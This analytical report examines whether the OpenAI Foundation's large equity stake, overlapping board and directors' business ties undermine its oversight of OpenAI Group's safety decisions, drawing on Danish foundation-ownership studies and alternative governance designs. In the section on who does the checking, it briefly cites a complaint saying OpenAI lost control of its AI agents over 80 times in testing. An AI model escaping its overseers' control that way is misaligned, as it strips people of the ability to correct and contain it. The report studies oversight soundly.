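From 1988, Danish law let savings banks become companies controlled by foundations, but most of a foundation's directors also had to sit on the bank's board. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor oversight. Parliament abolished the requirement for overlapping boards in 2011. The banks differed from the industrial companies in other ways, so the overlap may not have caused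 the failures.

The main study has a similar weakness. Successful companies may find it easier to list their shares or pay for a separate foundation office, so higher profits could lead to distance as well as result from it. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this with older data for 84 companies. A high distance score in 1998 predicted higher profits in 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict a high score later. That makes their explanation more plausible. But the index had no clear effect when they looked only at changes within each company, partly because foundations rarely changed their governance. Most of the six features in the index also had no clear effect on their own.

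The research offers only indirect evidence about OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards. It measures how well a foundation makes its company profitable, which is not the OpenAI Foundation's mission. A Foundation board with fewer shared directors might just push the company harder for profit. The finding about chief executives is the most likely to apply to OpenAI, because a board has to be able to challenge management whether it is protecting profits or safety.

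### Longer horizons and lower financial risk

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compares listed foundation-owned companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. The sample covers 296 companies from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned.

The foundation-owned companies invested more in buildings and equipment each year than the other companies did, by about 1.1% of assets. The average for the whole sample was 7.6% of assets. Their return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. After the 2008 financial crisis, their market value held up better relative to their assets, and they seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the evidence on jobs is weak.

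Listing on a stock exchange appears to reduce some of these advantages. In a separate comparison of foundation-owned companies, listed ones had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than private ones and invested much less. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders push for short-term earnings. This could be a concern for OpenAI as it prepares to go public. However, Hansmann and Thomsen found higher returns at listed companies in their Danish sample, so the effect may depend on the country, the period or which companies choose to list.

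Earlier research also supports the idea that foundations are patient owners. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Hansmann and Thomsen report that the earnings of foundation-owned Danish companies fluctuated less than those of other Danish companies between 1982 and 2008.

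Founders choose which companies to give away, and they rarely give a foundation a failing one. Schröder and Thomsen argue that this cannot explain results that last for decades, since the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average. But they accept that they cannot prove foundation ownership caused the difference in results. Several foundations that control companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation, paid for the research, and Thomsen has received funding from the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

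These studies are also about financial risk, such as debt and unstable profits, and a company with little debt can still sell something dangerous. The nearest evidence on wider responsibility comes from another study by the same two researchers, which covered 28 countries. Foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance measures, according to IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. This makes it less likely that foundations care only about money, but a good score does not show whether a company would hold back a profitable product because it might harm the public.

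### Where the comparison with OpenAI fails

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish between nonprofits that own a company for its income and those that own one to control what it does. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its company mainly for income. It pursues its charitable aims through grants, and its charter also requires it to provide a stable basis for the company's business. OpenAI's nonprofit was set up to control what its company does. Eldar and Ørberg wrote most of their article before the restructuring, but added that OpenAI now appears to be moving towards the income model. The OpenAI Foundation's safety powers suggest that it has not fully adopted that model.

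OpenAI's closest European counterparts may be DNV in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain, which inspect and certify ships and energy equipment. Each belongs to a foundation that holds all the votes and uses the profits for safety work and research. But these companies sell safety services, so safety conflicts with their revenue less often than it does at OpenAI.

Other nonprofits protect a company's purpose with little or no financial stake in it. At Triodos, a Dutch bank that finances environmental and social projects, a foundation holds the votes while investors receive the economic benefits. At Cafédirect, a British fair-trade company, a nonprofit holds one special share that lets it veto fundamental changes. These examples show that a nonprofit can protect a company's purpose without owning a quarter of its capital, though both businesses are tiny compared with OpenAI.

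Novo Nordisk also has no shareholder equivalent to Microsoft. Microsoft supplies OpenAI Group with computing power, holds a licence to its technology and sells competing products, so it can put pressure on the company without winning a shareholder vote. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could vote against Novo Nordisk's board or sell its shares, but it had no comparable supply, licensing or competitive relationship with the company.

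The law is different too. Danish foundations have a specialised regulator, which can demand information and make them spend a reasonable amount on their charitable purposes. Denmark tightened its rules in 1984, after a survey found that 64% of enterprise foundations had distributed nothing in 1982. In one later case, a foundation owned all of a company's shares but received only 6% of its surplus, and spent half of that on its stated purposes. The foundation argued that the company's investments and its own donations made up for this, but the regulator disagreed. American law sets no comparable payout rule for the OpenAI Foundation. But Danish regulators cannot second-guess a company's business decisions, whereas the agreements with California and Delaware deal directly with safety at OpenAI Group.

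The greatest difference may be that OpenAI still has to raise large sums from outside. Novo Nordisk funds its own operations and pays dividends to its owner. In 2024 its foundation received about $0.8 billion in dividends from the company and other investments, and made about $1.2 billion in grants. Danish foundation-owned companies generally rely little on outside capital, and the average company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample financed half of its assets with its own equity.

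A company in that position has to keep investors willing to fund it, even if they cannot choose its directors. Eldar and Ørberg argue that this kind of dependence helped Microsoft prevail over OpenAI's formally independent nonprofit board in 2023. Since then, OpenAI's spending commitments have made it more dependent on investors as a group.

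## Does its stake weaken the Foundation as guardian of the mission?

Critics worry that the Foundation has come to resemble an ordinary investor because nearly all of its wealth is in one company, it holds the same ordinary shares as investors do, and its stake is about as large as Microsoft's. Of the three, its dependence on one company most weakens it as guardian of the mission, but the overlap between its board and OpenAI Group's is probably a greater weakness than any of them.

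### Dependence, ordinary shares and parity

The similar size of the two stakes matters least. If Microsoft sold all its shares to other investors at the current price, the Foundation would still own about 24% of OpenAI Group and have almost all its money there, so a delayed release would cost it as much as before. The sale would mainly affect votes to remove a director, because anyone seeking a removal could no longer get the votes of a 25% stake by persuading Microsoft alone. This effect would be small, since the Foundation could refill the seat.

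A list of shareholders showing 24% next to 25% could lead people to think that Microsoft shares control of the company, which it doesn't.

Owning ordinary shares makes more difference. Under its old right to profits above the caps, the nonprofit would have received none of an extra $1 billion in payouts if profits were below the caps, and all of it if they were above. With a 24% stake, it receives $240 million in either case. It therefore gains moderately from ordinary commercial success, where it used to gain little. But the old right also created a conflict of interest, which would have been worst if AGI had pushed profits past the caps.

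The Foundation both owns shares in OpenAI and depends on them. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) calls its holding "a single, illiquid stake". If OpenAI had instead promised the Foundation $5 billion a year, the Foundation would want the company to stay solvent but would gain nothing from faster growth. The Foundation could also own some shares without depending on them, as many university endowments do.

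This dependence would matter most if the mission required OpenAI to let a competitor win. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter, commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The attorneys general made OpenAI Group adopt these principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

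If honouring the commitment cut OpenAI Group's value by 80% from $1.25 trillion, the Foundation would lose about $240 billion of its roughly $300 billion stake. Directors facing that loss might find reasons to doubt that the other project was careful enough, or close enough to AGI. OpenAI has given little indication of how it would decide.

### Directors with two sets of duties

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. They owe their duties to the mission at Foundation meetings, but at company meetings they usually have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. As Foundation directors, they also have to judge their own work on the company's board, and if they found it inadequate, they would have to vote themselves off.

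Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors acting in good faith could always keep the two roles apart. The attorneys general require directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps deliver.

Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to choose directors does little for the public if those directors are primarily loyal to the company. It would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unwanted takeover bid from Elon Musk. Whether the Class N shares protect the mission or OpenAI's managers from investors depends on who is on the Foundation's board.

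Critics suspected that the company controlled the charity even before the Foundation received its large stake. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* that the for-profit business effectively controlled the nonprofit, which had little direct equity at the time. When the restructuring took effect, experts told CalMatters that the company could still end up making the decisions. If the critics were right in both periods, the 26% stake cannot be the main cause of the company's control.

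Several directors also have business interests of their own. Not For Private Gain counted six in September 2026:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- David Vélez runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer.
- Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, also a customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi founded an investment firm that is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
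- Sam Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

All six sit on both boards and hold two-thirds of the seats on OpenAI Group's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares. It also reports that Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion.

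A director's stake in a supplier does not prove that the director favoured it. Directors can declare an interest and leave the room before a vote. But OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

These business ties would remain if the Foundation sold every share, and they do not always give directors a reason to favour speed. A bank that uses OpenAI's models wants them to be cheap and reliable. It may want new models quickly, but it could also suffer badly if one exposed its customers' data. An investor in one of OpenAI's suppliers has a more straightforward interest in OpenAI buying more.

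### Who does the checking

The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, so they need people who can examine the company's tests and incidents for them. The California complaint described below states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. A few directors could not investigate all of those cases by themselves.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations. In August it advertised more than 20 further jobs, naming roles in Alzheimer's research, grant operations, recruitment and managing grant programmes. It did not mention supervising OpenAI Group in the notice, which fits Taylor's description in court of the nonprofit as a "grantmaking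 organization".

The stake may have contributed to this imbalance even if it tempted no one. A charity with $300 billion of shares and a promise to give away $25 billion has to build a large grantmaking operation. Grants also bring public credit that the committee would not get for quietly delaying a model. Directors with limited time could neglect oversight because their grantmaking work has become so large.

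But the Foundation's wealth also lets it pay for proper oversight. Employing a hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, a tenth of the value of the grants it approved in the eight months to early December 2026. OpenAI Group must also provide it with staff for free, though they would be checking their own employer's work.

The committee may have more help than is publicly known. It can question OpenAI's safety staff, and the Foundation does not have to publish a list of its advisers. Still, the Foundation could answer this criticism by naming the people who do the work.

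### What has changed since September 2026

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general in September. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed it had met eight more, for which there was no sign of a breach. It listed three as possible breaches: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the resources OpenAI Group provides to the Foundation, and the independence of most of the company's directors. It was too early to judge two others, a second director who would serve only the Foundation and the first annual report on the mission.

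The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the director's post on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. He had led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings without voting.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI was responding to public anger over safety. It is right that two directors out of 11 cannot win a vote alone. But a board that wanted a quiet colleague would probably not have picked Christiano. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 15% over three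 years and listed slower development among the measures companies could take.

Christiano's vote should count for more on the committee than on the full board. The committee's other known members are Zico Kolter, D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone. If there are no others, half of the committee now serves only the Foundation. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took these risks. His appointment is the best evidence since September that the Foundation wants its oversight to work.

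The Foundation has made less progress in hiring an executive director. It announced the search in March but had not appointed anyone by September, and there is no public sign of an appointment since. An executive director who does not work for the company could hire oversight staff and challenge OpenAI's managers full-time.

OpenAI Group also does not appear to have published its first annual report on the mission by early December 2026, though the agreements of October 2025 require at least one a year. OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year can come some time after the year ends, and a few weeks' delay would do little harm. The report's content matters more than its timing, because it is the public's best chance of learning when the committee has intervened and what help it has. Christiano himself thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior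 and results".

### Whether the law can offset the stake

If OpenAI Group's directors follow the mission-only rule, the value of the Foundation's shares cannot influence a decision to release a model, however large the stake. It is hard to know whether they do. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasons, made at the time of each important decision. A record would make weak reasons easier to spot, though it would not expose a hidden motive. Not For Private Gain also lists a possible breach of the mission-only rule, but it bases this on OpenAI's safety incidents, not on evidence that any director considered profit.

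The attorneys general are the other safeguard, and California has become much more active. When the restructuring closed, Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Eleven months later he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)), and on 16 November 2026 he sued.

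*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct he considers dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit shows that California is willing to act against OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that the October 2025 agreement works. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which Attorney General Bonta could also use against a company that no charity controls. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI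 says it has engaged constructively. If the accusation is true, the regular meetings that the agreement provides for have not given the state the information it needs.

Bonta also named the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group. The complaint refers to them collectively as "OpenAI" and describes a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Lawyers often sue a parent organisation with its subsidiary, so the Foundation's inclusion may mean little. But the state is clearly not relying on the Foundation to help it supervise the company.

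Lawsuits like this one can give the Foundation a financial reason to favour safety. For every $1 billion that OpenAI Group paid in penalties or surrendered profits, the Foundation would bear about $240 million through its shares, whereas a guardian with no stake would lose no money. This helps only if penalties are large and likely enough to outweigh what the company gains by moving fast.

Some campaigners want Bonta to go further. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance does enough to protect it from conflicts of interest. The coalition also wants an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets before OpenAI lists its shares.

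### Growth, grants and protection from other shareholders

OpenAI presents the stake as a strength. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that nonprofit direction would keep charitable funding "commensurate with" the company's revenues and profits. On this view, commercial growth serves the mission because it pays for more grants.

The stake has made far larger grants possible, including the $1 billion or more that OpenAI announced in March 2026. If the money helps cure diseases or protect people from dangerous uses of AI, it advances the mission directly.

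But the argument ties growth only to the Foundation's budget, which is one part of the mission. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, more money for Alzheimer's research would not make the model safe to release. The Foundation also does not need such a large stake to fund the grants it has promised. The full $25 billion is about 8% of what its shares were worth at the $1.25 trillion valuation.

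The Foundation's grants can also create conflicts of interest. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation saved the other shareholders their share of the cost, about three-quarters.

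The AI resilience programme, which is meant to prepare society for the risks of advanced AI, is more delicate because it could fund research that exposes dangers in OpenAI's own models, which could reduce the company's sales. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. His background could make him reluctant to fund such work, but he has publicly urged rival developers to test one another's models, which would expose OpenAI to scrutiny. The programme's grants will be better evidence of its willingness to fund this research than his career is.

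If the Foundation's ordinary shares count in a vote to remove a director, they also help it resist hostile investors. The benefit is modest because the Foundation can appoint a replacement anyway.

### Three other designs

The Foundation could keep its Class N shares and own no ordinary shares, much as the nonprofit behind Cafédirect protects that company with one special share. It could transfer its ordinary shares to a second charity that made grants and had no say over OpenAI's safety decisions, since giving them to investors would waste charitable assets. The public would then still benefit from the company's growth without the Foundation itself profiting from it.

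A guardian with no financial stake in OpenAI Group would need its own income, because asking the company for a budget every year would make it dependent in a new way. An endowment of $5 billion earning 4% would provide $200 million a year, enough for a large oversight staff. Such a guardian might stop useful products too readily, since it would lose no money by doing so. The mission limits that risk, because the directors would still have to consider the benefits people miss when a release is delayed.

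Alternatively, the Foundation could keep control but gradually diversify. If it sold three-quarters of its ordinary shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation, it would have a 6% stake worth $75 billion, plus $225 billion in other assets. A 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would then cost it 2.5% of its assets instead of about 10%.

Diversifying would also make a safety delay easier for the Foundation to accept. In the earlier example of a delay that makes an accident less likely, the harm to outsiders needed to justify the delay would fall from $450 billion with a 24% stake to about $113 billion with a 6% stake. But selling that much stock would take years, and a fund that tracked the stock market would still own shares in Microsoft and other companies that profit from AI.

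The Foundation could instead keep its assets and reduce the overlap between its board and the company's. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their seats at OpenAI Group, six of the Foundation's 11 directors would serve only the Foundation, and that majority could judge the company's directors without judging themselves. The remaining shared directors and the observers would keep the Foundation informed, which the Danish research on managerial distance suggests is useful.

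The table compares the three designs. The middle column assumes that three-quarters of the shares are sold, and the last column assumes that a majority of Foundation directors serve only the Foundation.

| Worry | Control but no shares | Diversified assets | Separate board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI Group | Gone | Much smaller | Remains |
| It gains when OpenAI's share price rises | Gone | Smaller | Remains |
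| Its stake is about the same size as Microsoft's | Gone | Gone | Remains |
| Most directors owe duties to both organisations | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Some directors' businesses deal with OpenAI | Remains | Remains | Smaller if the directors without such ties form the majority |
| It has no known oversight staff | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Separating the boards would be the easiest change to make soon, because the Foundation can already appoint different people to OpenAI Group's board and would not need a buyer for its shares or a second charity. It would also address the weakness that critics identified before the Foundation had a large stake. The choice of directors would still matter, because six people who owed their seats to Altman or Taylor might not be independent in practice.

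The Foundation could diversify once OpenAI lists its shares, and would then lose less money if a separate board chose caution. Neither diversification nor a separate board would give the committee the specialists it needs, but the Foundation could start hiring them now.
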